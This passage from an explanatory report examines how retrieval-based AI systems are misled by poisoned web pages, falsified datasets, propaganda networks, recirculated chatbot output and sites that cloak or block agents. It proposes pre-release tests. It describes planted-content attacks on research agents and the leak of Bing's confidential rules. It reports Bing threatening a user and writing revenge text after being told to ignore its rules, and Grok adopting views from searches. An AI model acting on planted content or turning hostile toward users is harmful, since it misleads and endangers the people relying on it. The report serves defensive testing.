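After an early version of the paper became public, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements reported that people were already planting content there to influence AI answers. The moderators changed their moderation in response. Zhang and colleagues then adapted 460 questions from supplement forums and simulated an attacker trying to make Co-STORM recommend a nonexistent compound. The planted text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of all reports mentioned the compound.

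Co-STORM's exposure fell from 60.6% on the original topics to 21.5% on the supplement questions, which the researchers attribute to the greater variety of the supplement questions. Its rate of mention after exposure changed little, from 50.6% to 46.5%. A tester who had measured only the original topics would have predicted the agent's reaction to planted supplement advice fairly well but greatly overestimated its exposure. However, the rates of mention after exposure are similar only on average. Among the original topics with any exposure, Co-STORM's rate ranged from 14% for product comparisons to 89% for brunch recommendations.

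Moderators can't be relied on to catch everything. Zhang and colleagues cite an editor whose hundreds of fake articles about Russian history on the Chinese Wikipedia went undiscovered for more than a decade. The researchers therefore also tried defences inside the agent. Excluding sites with user-generated content blocks this attack and lowered the average quality score of Co-STORM's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warn that the score is not very sensitive to the choice of sources, so it may miss the loss of useful first-hand advice. Another common defence discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, since some older attacks relied on garbled strings of words. Here it would have discarded ordinary Reddit posts instead of the planted sentences, which were more fluent.

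Other agents download data and analyse it. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested whether a falsified dataset could change an agent's scientific conclusions. They took real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and made two false versions of each, one that contradicted the finding the original data supported and one that exaggerated it. The hiring data, for example, ended in 2021, so they added results from made-up later studies. They also wrote a description for each false dataset that supported its false conclusion. The files contained no hidden instructions for the agent, so this was not an indirect prompt injection.

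The researchers then asked three agents to investigate each subject, without mentioning any dataset. Gemini accepted the false findings without caveats in 62.0% of its final reports, Claude in 55.3% and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 31.3%. The agents retrieved the false dataset in 84.2% of all 450 runs and flagged a problem with it in 6%. One agent stated that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study, although nothing in its description indicated this. In some runs, the agent cast doubt on the genuine data instead.

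About 59% of the runs in which an agent retrieved the dataset ended in full acceptance. This figure is a better guide to real use than the 84.2%, which depends on how four data-sharing platforms ranked a new upload and on the search tools the researchers supplied. For ethical reasons, the researchers kept the datasets in private repositories but made them look public to the agents.

More demanding instructions reduced the share of runs that ended in a false conclusion, from 61% with a one-sentence request to 27% when the user asked for a critical analysis. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to agents not retrieving the dataset. But retrieval fell only from 91% to 77%, so most of the improvement must have come after retrieval. Among runs that retrieved the dataset, the share with a false conclusion fell from about 68% to 35%. The agents seem to have set the data aside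 more often as unsuitable for the analysis, but they did not become significantly better at noticing the manipulation.

Gyevnár and colleagues got much better results when they instructed the agents to audit each dataset. The audit involved looking for publications that cite the dataset, checking signs of its reputation, scanning it for statistical anomalies, comparing it with related data and considering whether someone had tampered with it. The agents fully accepted the dataset in none of 150 runs, which by the rule of three supports a rate below about 2% for falsified data of this kind. They still used it in 40% of runs, but with reservations. An attacker who knew about the audit could prepare for it by inflating download counts, which the researchers describe as easy on most of these platforms, or by uploading several false datasets that agree with one another. Even so, the experiment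 found a serious weakness and a workable remedy without waiting for a real attack, as one would hope of a test before release.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of retrieval poisoning is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. It republishes claims from Russian state media and similar sources in dozens of languages, and produced about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them (one of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month), so several research groups suspected the articles were meant for AI systems.

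NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) supports this suspicion with an audit. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, took 15 false claims the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. When asked why Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, which he had not done, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

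*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal later that year, reports far lower figures. In April 2025, the researchers tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok with 13 prompts, repeating each from Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to a Pravda site.

Much of the gap comes from differences in how the two groups worded their prompts and scored the answers. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a malicious user who wanted to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Another third were worded as if the false claim were true. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, whereas the Harvard journal's researchers counted answers that confirmed the claim. The two groups also tested different sets of chatbots.

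The two audits' results are much closer on a simpler measure. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers (12%) linked to a Pravda article with a false claim, which is close to the 8% in the later audit. Most of the roughly 150 answers that NewsGuard classed as misinformation therefore had no such link. Some of those chatbots may have used a Pravda page without citing it, but others may have found the claim elsewhere or gone along with the prompt. The 33% is therefore a poor estimate of the network's own influence, and is more useful as a measure of how chatbots respond when people press them with false claims.

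The two groups also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames flooding, meaning that the network publishes so much that its pages crowd into search results. The researchers blame data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover. They base this on the later audit, in which all 34 answers that referred to Pravda sites came from narrow prompts. NewsGuard's own prompts produced 14, and the other 20 came from prompts that the researchers had written to match obscure Pravda stories, such as one about biological laboratories in Armenia. Three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none, although flooding should produce links to Pravda for many kinds of question, including well-covered ones.

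This is good evidence that a lack of reliable coverage matters, but it doesn't show that nobody was manipulating the results. A publisher can create a data void by inventing a claim so specific that no one else has written about it, and a network with millions of articles will create many. Guerra and colleagues did the same on a small scale, and one page per void was often enough. Publishing more articles about the same claim seems to matter less. When Liu and colleagues gave matched invented topics between one and 20 articles on the same site, total citations rose from 24 to 128, about a fivefold increase for 20 times as many articles. The network may have its effect mainly by covering many obscure claims, and less by repeating each one.

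The remedy depends on whether a model gets false claims from search results or from its training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from a research group at the Atlantic Council, notes that an AI company can keep known propaganda sites out of its search results by blocking their domains. NewsGuard thinks this work would never end, because the Pravda network keeps adding domains and the same claims remain available from the state media it copies. DFRLab is more worried about training data. It found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in the Common Crawl archive by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. If a future model learned false claims from those pages, ordinary pre-deployment tests could catch the errors.

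NewsGuard asked chatbots about a staged video of Ukrainian fighters burning an effigy of Trump, and one chatbot based its answer on a Pravda network article dated 20 February 2025. A developer releasing a chatbot that January could not have tested it on this claim, but could have used similar articles about invented events to measure how often it trusted a lone partisan website.

Reusing NewsGuard's questions after the audit would have been less informative. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2025) describes an informal retest that November in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims, including the one about the effigy, and linked to fact-checkers. The models may have improved, but the links also show that reliable pages about these claims now existed, so the questions no longer tested how a chatbot behaves in a data void. Measuring that requires testers to keep inventing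 claims that nobody has refuted yet.

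## Systems that retrieve the traces of their own outputs

The traveller who posted the chatbot's invented permit rule for the Skerra ferry did so in good faith, whereas retrieval poisoning requires someone who wants to mislead a system. The forum thread is a trace of the chatbot, meaning something that is on the web because of what the chatbot wrote earlier. Screenshots of strange replies and news stories about them are also traces.

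A trace gets back into an answer in four steps:

1. The system gives an answer, which may be false, odd or just memorable.
2. People publish it, quote it or discuss it.
3. A search engine adds those pages to its index.
4. The same system, a later version or a competitor's product retrieves one of the pages and treats it as evidence.

Some traces, unlike the permit thread, are evidence about the system itself rather than the world. They may concern its name, its opinions or how it treated a user. A new model starts with something like a data void on these subjects, because its training text ends before its release and contains little or nothing about how it behaves in use.

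### Bing and Marvin von Hagen

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got it to print its internal codename, Sydney, and what appeared to be its confidential rules, and he posted a screenshot on Twitter. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him. The chatbot correctly listed some public details of his life and then called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". Von Hagen tweeted about this reply on 14 February, so he probably posted the first screenshot around 9 February.

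No test before the launch could have included that screenshot, because it showed the launched product. A tester who asked about von Hagen in January would presumably have seen a harmless profile of a student.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, also asked Bing about von Hagen. The answer mentioned the tweet about the rules. But when Thompson asked whether the tweet bothered it, Bing said no and praised von Hagen's curiosity. A few questions later, Thompson told Bing to pretend its rules did not apply. Bing then wrote several paragraphs about taking revenge, which vanished before he could save them.

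The system found the same trace both times but reacted differently, so a tester would learn little from a single trial with such a page. The trace was also only part of the cause. Time reports that Bing threatened a philosophy professor and declared its love for a newspaper columnist, and mentions no retrieved page in either case. Microsoft attributed the erratic replies to long conversations, saying that 15 or more questions could derail the chatbot. Testers could have found the general tendency toward erratic replies before release, but not the post that directed it at von Hagen.

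### Grok 4's surname and opinions

In July 2025, users asked Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's company xAI, for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about an earlier Grok model, which had called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on X, Musk's social network.

Grok 4 also searched when users asked for its opinions. On 11 July the programmer Simon Willison described asking it to say in one word which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine (Willison (2025), in *Grok*). Its displayed reasoning included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model searched more widely and produced a table of arguments from both sides.

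Musk writes his own posts, so only the run that searched for Grok's earlier statements could have formed a feedback loop. But the surname and opinion failures both began when a question about Grok led it to search the web for an answer. Willison found nothing in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, that told Grok to consult Musk. His best guess was that Grok did so because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI.

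xAI gave a similar explanation on 15 July. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but since it was xAI's product, it looked up what the company or Musk had said. Two days earlier, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) records, a comment in the system prompt had already promised a fix to the underlying model.

On 15 July, xAI announced a fix that changed Grok's prompt, adding a line that instructed it to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison (2025) also found an instruction that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" on Grok's identity and preferences. These instructions could change when Grok searched and which sources it relied on, but the memes were still online.

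### When a warning or a joke gets lost

A trace can mislead a system even when the page around it explains that the content is false. In January 2023 NewsGuard published paragraphs that ChatGPT had written in the style of vaccine sceptics, to show how easily it produced disinformation. One falsely claimed that Pfizer had secretly added an ingredient to its COVID-19 vaccine for children to reduce the risk of heart conditions. The following month a reporter got Bing's chatbot to repeat ChatGPT's text word for word, as TechCrunch's *AI is eating itself* (2023) describes. Bing cited pages that clearly labelled the text as disinformation, but its answer contained no warning.

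The reporter was deliberately testing Bing rather than asking an ordinary question such as whether vaccines are safe, so the case doesn't show how often patients would have seen the claim. But it shows that a system can retrieve a quotation and leave out the sentence that explains it. A tester could check for this failure with any labelled example of false text.

A month later, Bing told users that Google had shut down its chatbot, Bard. Willison (2023) and The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023) traced this claim to a joke on the forum Hacker News. When a user asked Bard about its closure, Bard cited the joke. The user tweeted the reply, a news article discussed the tweet, and Bing cited the article. A system that counted sources would by then have found the claim on a forum, on Twitter and in the news, although all three came from one joke.

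### How much AI search cites machine-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, a May 2026 audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos estimated how many of the pages cited by AI search systems are AI-generated. They put 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary user interfaces. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and ran it through Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing. Pangram classed 3,056 of those 19,154 pages, about 16%, as AI-generated.

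The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's true rate is probably higher, because the 7.3% is a share of all the pages it cited, including those whose text the researchers could not extract.

The overall figure of 16% is probably also too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts prepared for testing it, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same share of the AI-generated cited pages and wrongly flagged no human ones, the true figure would be about 23%.

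Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, found a much higher rate for ChatGPT. They estimated that 38.9% of the pages it cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. Most of their questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or people, which attract a lot of marketing text. They also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI writing.

None of these figures measures how often feedback loops occur. A page counts as AI-generated if any model wrote it, even if it is accurate and the system citing it had no part in writing it. The figures also leave out cases like the traveller on Skerra who repeats a chatbot's mistake in their own words. The figures do show that these systems don't reliably keep AI-generated pages out of their answers.

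### Feeding a model its own articles

Druck and Smith also simulated the loop. They gave a model a question and the pages that a commercial AI system had cited for it, and collected ten answers. The model then expanded one answer into an online article, which replaced one of the original pages. They repeated this for 20 rounds. In a more realistic version, the new articles joined a pool of pages and competed with the originals in a search.

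A question counted as "collapsed" when all ten answers named the same items or, for questions without a list of items, when every pair of answers compared said essentially the same thing. This happened by the end of 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. With search, GPT-5.2 Chat collapsed on 77.2% of the comparison questions, up from 2% at the start. No collapse occurred in a control run without the model's own articles.

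Replacing just one of the original pages with such an article raised the share of collapsed comparison questions from 3% to 22.8%. At that stage the model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. This was partly because its own articles answered the question more directly. But even among pages with top marks for directness, relevance and organisation, the model cited its own 38.2% of the time and the originals 13.3%.

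The real web would probably change more slowly than the simulated one, where nobody published new human-written pages and the model's own articles made up a growing share of the pool. Druck and Smith measured how far the answers narrowed, not whether they became false. They ran the question "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" nine times, and different names remained each time. A developer could have learned from such a test that the answers would narrow, but not which streamers would disappear from them.

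A test that measures only accuracy can miss a system's growing dependence on machine-written sources. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions with ten web pages each and added up to 20 machine-written articles per question. When these articles made up 67% of the pool, they filled about 80% of the top ten results. Answer accuracy hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with a standard keyword ranker and from 68.4% to 70.2% with a language model as the ranker. The articles summarised the original pages and were correct more often than those pages, which helps to explain the stable accuracy.

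### Performative prediction

Earlier work in machine learning studied models that change their own data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In ordinary machine learning the data distribution is fixed, but here it depends on the parameters θ of the deployed model, so the paper writes it as D(θ).

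Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on a data point Z. Suppose the developer repeatedly retrains the model on the data that the last version produced:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t)

A performatively stable point is a model θ_S that this procedure leaves unchanged:

θ_S = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_S)

Retraining does not always reach such a point. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less, the prediction will alternate between 0 and 1 with each retraining. A traffic app's reports could alternate in a similar way if reporting a clear road sent enough drivers there to block it.

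Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

- **ε** limits how strongly the model affects its data. If the parameters change by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that distance.
- **γ** is the minimum curvature of the loss. A larger γ gives the loss a more sharply defined minimum.
- **β** limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

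Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining is guaranteed to converge if this factor is below 1. In one example, a model predicts the bias of a coin, and that bias depends partly on the prediction. Retraining follows θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t, where μ is the part of the bias that the prediction does not affect. With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and settles near 0.143. The best value is 0.25, so a stable model need not be the best one.

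A pre-release test runs the new model on a web that the old model helped to shape. In the framework's terms, it measures the average loss ℓ(Z; θ_new) over D(θ_old), whereas users will experience the average over D(θ_new). The two averages are close if the new model's answers hardly change the web, or change it in much the same way as the old model's did.

The convergence theorem is harder to apply to retrieval. A search system can enter a loop without any retraining, because new pages change its context while its weights stay the same. The theorem also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. But the web keeps old pages, and it also changes because of events unrelated to the model, such as the battery fire on Skerra. There is also no reason to expect a language model to meet the theorem's conditions on the loss, or to expect ε to be small when one forum thread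 can change an answer from yes to no.

Stability would not be enough anyway, because a false answer can be stable. If every page about the Skerra ferry repeated the invented permit, the chatbot's answers would agree with its sources. The theory does suggest that the strength of the feedback matters. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later survey with the same main title, describes a related result for generative models trained on their own output. Retraining converges if the share of generated data in future training sets is small enough.

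### When a false claim spreads and when it dies out

For retrieval, a simple recursion shows how much the strength of the feedback matters. Let N_t be the number of pages that repeat a false claim in week t. Users ask a questions a week on the topic. Each page adds k to the chance that an answer repeats the claim, up to a maximum of 1. People turn a share s of those answers into new pages, and a share d of the existing pages disappears or gets corrected each week. Then

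N_{t+1} = N_t + a · s · min(k · N_t, 1) − d · N_t

While the claim is still rare, this becomes

N_{t+1} = (1 + a·k·s − d) · N_t

The number of pages that repeat the claim grows if the republication rate, a·k·s, is greater than the removal rate, d, and shrinks if it is smaller.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten pages mention the Skerra permit and that k = 0.04, s = 0.05 and d = 0.2. In winter people ask 50 questions a week about bicycles on the ferry, so each page leads to 0.1 new pages a week. In summer they ask 150, so each page leads to 0.3.

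| Week | Pages in winter | Pages in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 25.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 36.3 |

The model is the same in both columns, but the claim dies out in winter and spreads in summer. Growth stops near 38 pages because by then every answer repeats the claim. A tester in winter could not have predicted the summer result without also knowing how traffic would change.

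Chance also matters when few pages contain the claim. If pages appear and disappear independently at the summer rates, a claim that starts on one page dies out with probability d/(a·k·s), or two thirds, while one that starts on ten pages dies out with a probability of about 2%. So even someone who knew all the rates could not predict whether one forum post would start a lasting error.

Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues built a fuller model in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), with separate stores for the web, a search engine, a training set and a language model. In their scenario for the present, people reuse far more search results than AI answers, and bad answers are slightly rarer among reused material than in a world without generative AI. Bad answers are about ten times as common in their scenario for the future, where people rely mostly on AI and check less.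 These results depend on parameters the researchers chose rather than measured. They also found that bad answers are less likely to form an early majority if a system declines to answer when it has little information, though it then leaves more questions unanswered.

A developer can lower k by training the model, even without knowing the other rates. If training cut k to a third of its value in the Skerra example, the growth rate in the summer column would start at its winter value and the claim would die out.

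### Planting traces before release

Nobody could have foreseen the von Hagen screenshot, but the behaviour was much more foreseeable. Musk had posted on X for years before Grok 4 existed, so a tester with a list of controversial questions and access to the search log could have found the model's searches for his views before release. Willison reproduced one at his first attempt. Testers could also have detected the surname failure without the "MechaHitler" meme. If a log shows a model searching the web for its own surname, the tester can plant a page that gives it a ridiculous one and see whether the model adopts it.

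For a case like von Hagen's, testers could invent 100 people and write a short profile of each. Half the profiles would mention that the person had published the chatbot's confidential rules. The testers would then ask the system about each person several times and compare the rates of hostile replies between the two groups. They would need both groups because Bing was also hostile to people who had leaked nothing, so hostile replies about people whose profiles mention the leak would not be enough to show a reaction to it.

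A developer can also run Druck and Smith's procedure on an unreleased model, since it needs only the model, some questions and a set of saved pages. Their experiment did not test whether a false statement survives several rounds of answers and articles, but a developer could test this by adding one to the first article.

"What is your surname?" is an obvious test question in hindsight, but it may not have been in June 2025, and the next embarrassing trace may concern something that no tester has listed. An invented page also lacks the thousands of replies, copies and news stories that surround a real meme, so a model that passes a test with one planted page may still repeat a real meme.

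The remedy also needs testing, because a model that disregards all web content about itself will ignore the memes but may also deny a real fault that its developer has announced. Testers should therefore plant some true pages about the system among the false ones and check that its answers still reflect the true pages.

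## Tools and websites that change or fail after testing

Planted pages and returning traces both put false information on the web. A system can also fail when every page is accurate, because it receives an old copy of a page, an empty page or no page. Suppose the Skerra ferry operator announces its ban on electric bicycles promptly and clearly, but its website now blocks automated visitors. A chatbot that read the operator's page in last month's test must now rely on a travel blog.

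### The same agent on saved pages and on the live web

*UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the live web affects results by giving agents the same research tasks with live search and with a snapshot. The model and surrounding software stayed the same. The table gives the task completion scores.

| Task set | Model | Live web | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL Web Search | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 24.5% | 59.0% |
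| BFCL Web Search | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.0% | 78.5% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 33.3% |
| MultiAgentBench Research | GPT-4o mini | 30.6% | 68.3% |

All four scores were higher on the snapshot, by 7 to 37.7 points. But the researchers built the snapshot from the tasks' official reference sources and checked it by hand, so the agents searched a collection chosen to contain the evidence they needed. Zhu and colleagues therefore warn against attributing the gap to changes in the web. The gap does show that a score on saved pages can poorly predict the score on live ones, and is likely to be too high.

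Cluttered pages explain only part of the gap. Qwen took 4.3 steps per task in both settings, but it processed about 127,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on the live web and 17,000 from the snapshot. GPT-4o mini, however, processed about the same amount in both settings and still gained the most from the snapshot.

The researchers also traced four problems across three BFCL questions. In each case, the same model succeeded in the snapshot run and failed in the live run.

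In one test question, an agent had to name the richest person, according to Forbes in April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The country is China, and the expected answer was Zhang Yiming. The live search returned a Wikipedia snippet based on an older ranking that put Zhong Shanshan first, and the agent gave that name. When the researchers removed the snippets, the agent had to open pages itself, and Forbes repeatedly refused it access. When it reached its limit of 20 steps, it named Changpeng Zhao, the only candidate supported by an article it could open in full.

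Another question depended on the website of Worth School in England. The snapshot had two of the school's pages, one announcing a future headmaster and one with a welcome from the current one, so the agent could tell the two headmasters apart. On the live web, the school's site refused every request. The agent turned to other sources, some of which named the successor. It found the right name but could not confirm it and ran out of steps.

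The order of search results caused a less obvious failure. A question about the mayor of mixed martial arts champion Jon Jones's hometown was based on the assumption that the hometown was Rochester, New York. The live search ranked Endicott, New York, first, so the agent spent its remaining steps looking for the spouse of Endicott's mayor. Each step was reasonable given the one before, and a person could easily have done the same.

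The last problem, also from the tea question, was clutter. A live copy of a Wikipedia page about the tea had about 13,000 characters and opened with menus and a donation link. The saved Forbes record that provided the answer in the snapshot run had 176 characters. These are different pages, so the comparison illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it.

A tester can simulate all four problems before release by supplying an old snippet, blocking a page, reordering the results or adding menus. The tester can then count how often the agent gives a wrong answer and how often it reports that it could not check.

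The right reaction is partly a design choice. On a different BFCL question, Zhu and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash on the live web with two sets of surrounding software. The model gave up after three steps with BFCL's own software, which offered "I do not know" as a standard reply, but kept searching and found the right answer with the software Zhu and colleagues built. Persistence also led the agent in the tea question to Changpeng Zhao, so developers need to test both for giving up too early and for persisting until the agent reaches a wrong answer.

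### Tools that change their format or meaning

An agent's tools can change as well. Suppose the Skerra operator's booking tool returns a field called "spaces" with the value 4, for four bicycle spaces. If an update renames the field, the agent's software will probably report an error, and someone will fix it. If the field keeps its name but now counts car spaces, the agent gets no sign of the change and books a sailing that has no room for the bicycle.

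Format alone can have a large effect on a model's score. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3% when Zhu and colleagues replaced the benchmark's text commands with structured calls to tools that did the same things. Judging from the run records, most of the gain probably came from fewer requests that the software could not read. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much newer model, still has this problem, and unreadable output accounted for 37.8% of its failure labels.

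Developers can guard against a changed format by checking that every result has the structure they expect. A changed meaning is harder to catch because the result can still have that structure. A tool simulator, which imitates a real tool's likely responses, would also keep the old meaning until someone updated it. Explanatory labels in the results, such as "bicycle spaces: 4", help, but the company that runs the tool decides whether to include them.

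### Pages that arrive without their content

A server's response to a page request includes a status code, where 200 means success and 403 means refusal. Software that fetches pages often treats 200 as proof that it has the page, but the server may have sent something else, such as a bot check or an empty template that a browser fills in by running the page's scripts.

Zhang (2026) measured how often successful responses to web requests are unusable in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*. Over three days in October 2026, he requested 7,293 pages, including pages from popular and less popular sites and sources cited in an older set of AI answers. He fetched each page with a simple program that downloads the text and again with a browser that runs scripts. A language model classified the results. A successful response counted as unusable if it lacked the page's main content or kept less than half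 of the sentences and figures in the browser's copy.

The simple program received code 200 for 60.2% of the pages, but 20.9% of those responses were unusable. The unusable share ranged from 9.8% for pages that sites had listed for AI systems to 26.3% for pages on the 10,000 most popular sites. Empty frames and partial content were the most common problems on ordinary websites. Among the cited sources, robot tests and block pages made up 8.2% of successful responses, and four document and scholarly hosts supplied two thirds of them.

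The true rate may be somewhat lower than 20.9%, because the classifier labeled too many pages as unusable. On one part of the data it gave 25.5%, and a more careful review of a sample lowered this estimate to 20.0%. All the requests came from a single location. Since the sample does not reflect how often agents visit each page, the rate for a given product could be quite different.

Zhang also requested made-up addresses on each site. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned code 200, which signals success, for a page that did not exist, and some of these sent their homepage instead. An agent that follows an outdated link on such a site can receive a readable page about something else.

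Simple checks detect most of these failures. The best combination flagged a response if it redirected to the homepage, resembled the site's reply to an invented address or contained fewer than 930 characters. It caught 86% of unusable responses in the reviewed sample, with false alarms on about 6% of usable ones. It caught 79% when the sample excluded invented addresses, which are easier to catch. A trained text classifier caught 91% but raised more than twice as many false alarms. Qwen3-32B, a general language model, caught only 57% because it classified most empty frames as content, so a developer shouldn't assume that the model will detect a missing page by itself.

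Loading every page in a browser would solve part of the problem, but in Zhang's tests it took about 12 times as long, and some sites blocked the browser. Using the browser only for flagged pages worked about as well. It reduced the share of bad responses that slipped through from 25.7% to 7.8% and sent only a fifth of the pages to the browser.

These failures can also distort a test's own results. Zhang checked whether web pages that had supported claims in 2023 still did so. When he treated every response with code 200 as the page itself, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have stopped supporting their claims. When he removed the unusable responses, the figure was 5.8%. A team that checks a chatbot's citations without removing such responses could wrongly conclude that the chatbot had misquoted its sources.

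### Fifty tool calls in one task

Small failure rates add up over a long task. Suppose an agent makes 50 tool calls and each returns sound content 99% of the time. If the calls are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

If each tool call independently has a 99% chance of returning a sound result, an agent that makes 50 calls per task will receive at least one bad result in about four tasks out of ten. In a test made of five-call tasks, this would happen in only about 5% of tasks, because 0.99^5 is about 0.95. For a 95% chance that all 50 results are sound, each call would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

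Real calls are rarely independent. If 99% of calls return sound results, the chance that all 50 calls in a task do so is between 50% and 99%. It is 99% if every call goes to a single website that is either working or down for the whole task, and 50% if no task has more than one bad result. A tester who knows only the success rate per call therefore can't calculate the rate per task, and needs to run tasks of realistic length.

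An agent can also recover from a bad result. If it detected 79% of bad results, as Zhang's simple checks did for real pages, and always found a sound replacement, the chance of finishing with only sound content would rise from about 60% to 90%. This estimate is optimistic, because in the Worth School case the agent knew that the page was missing and found no replacement.

### When the tester and the user receive different pages

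A website can send different pages to different visitors. It can tell them apart by the User-Agent, a line of text in every request that names the visiting software. OpenAI's program for fetching pages on a user's behalf is named ChatGPT-User, and Anthropic's is named Claude-User. A site can also check the visitor's network address and technical signs of whether the visitor is a real browser.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested whether websites respond differently when only the visitor's name changes. They visited popular sites as an ordinary Chrome browser and under 15 other identities, all within a minute or two. Because pages also change on their own, they fetched each one three times as Chrome and counted only differences larger than this natural variation. Of 4,705 sites that served Chrome, 21.2% refused a visitor called ChatGPT-User and 4.6%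 sent it altered content. For Claude-User, the figures were 17.7% and 3.2%. Only 5.7% refused a made-up research robot, so most of the refusals depended on the well-known name.

The researchers used Anthropic's real Claude-User tool to request 180 pages whose sites had blocked their imitation of it. The tool retrieved 77% of the pages, and the sites blocked it on only 2%. In most of the remaining cases, the tool did not fetch the page because of its own restrictions, such as following the site's published rules for bots. Many sites apparently check whether a visitor using the Claude-User name comes from one of Anthropic's published addresses.

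Sites that refuse some visitors but not others can bias a test in either direction. An outside evaluator who writes a script and labels it as an AI agent will be refused pages that the product's users can reach, and may blame the model for the failures. A developer who saves pages with an ordinary browser will have a snapshot that includes pages the product can't open. Refusal rates also vary with where the test runs. On a smaller set of homepages, 16.0% of sites refused the imitation ChatGPT-User on a home connection and 11.9% refused it from an Australian data centre.

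The choice of browser also affects whether sites block an automated visit. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited 10,000 sites with four browser set-ups. Sites blocked Chromium running without a visible window on 15% of visits, compared with 7% for the other set-ups. The researchers also reviewed 81 papers based on automated browsing and found that 83% did not discuss blocking, so readers of those papers can't tell which sites dropped out of the results.

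When a website refuses to serve a page, a model's answer usually changes. Chen and colleagues had six open models answer questions using either the real page or a block page, for 38 refused pages. Depending on the model, the two answers differed materially 83 to 100 percentage points more often than answers from two ordinary copies of the same page.

Deliberate deception of agents seems rare. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy, and two of these served instructions for coding agents. In the most troubling case, a major news publisher sent AI visitors a page with a bank's sponsored text but sent people and Google's search robot the page without it. A tester who opened the link in a browser to check an answer would not have seen the advertisement. The researchers recommend that AI search systems also fetch pages as a browser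 and flag any text that appears only in the agent's copy.

The safest test uses the product's own fetching system, with the same name, addresses and browser, and records what it receives. Access is fairly steady from week to week. When the researchers repeated their visits four or five days later, 98.6% of the refusals of AI visitors recurred. But the results can still become outdated. Cloudflare and Akamai, two companies that deliver and protect web pages, handle traffic for 49% of the sites in the study and account for 75% of the refusals. A single new rule at either company could close thousands of sites to an agent that had read them without trouble in testing.

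### Instructions hidden in tool results

Unlike the other failures here, indirect prompt injection is deliberate, but it does not need a false claim either. A page about the Skerra ferry could be entirely accurate and still contain a hidden instruction.

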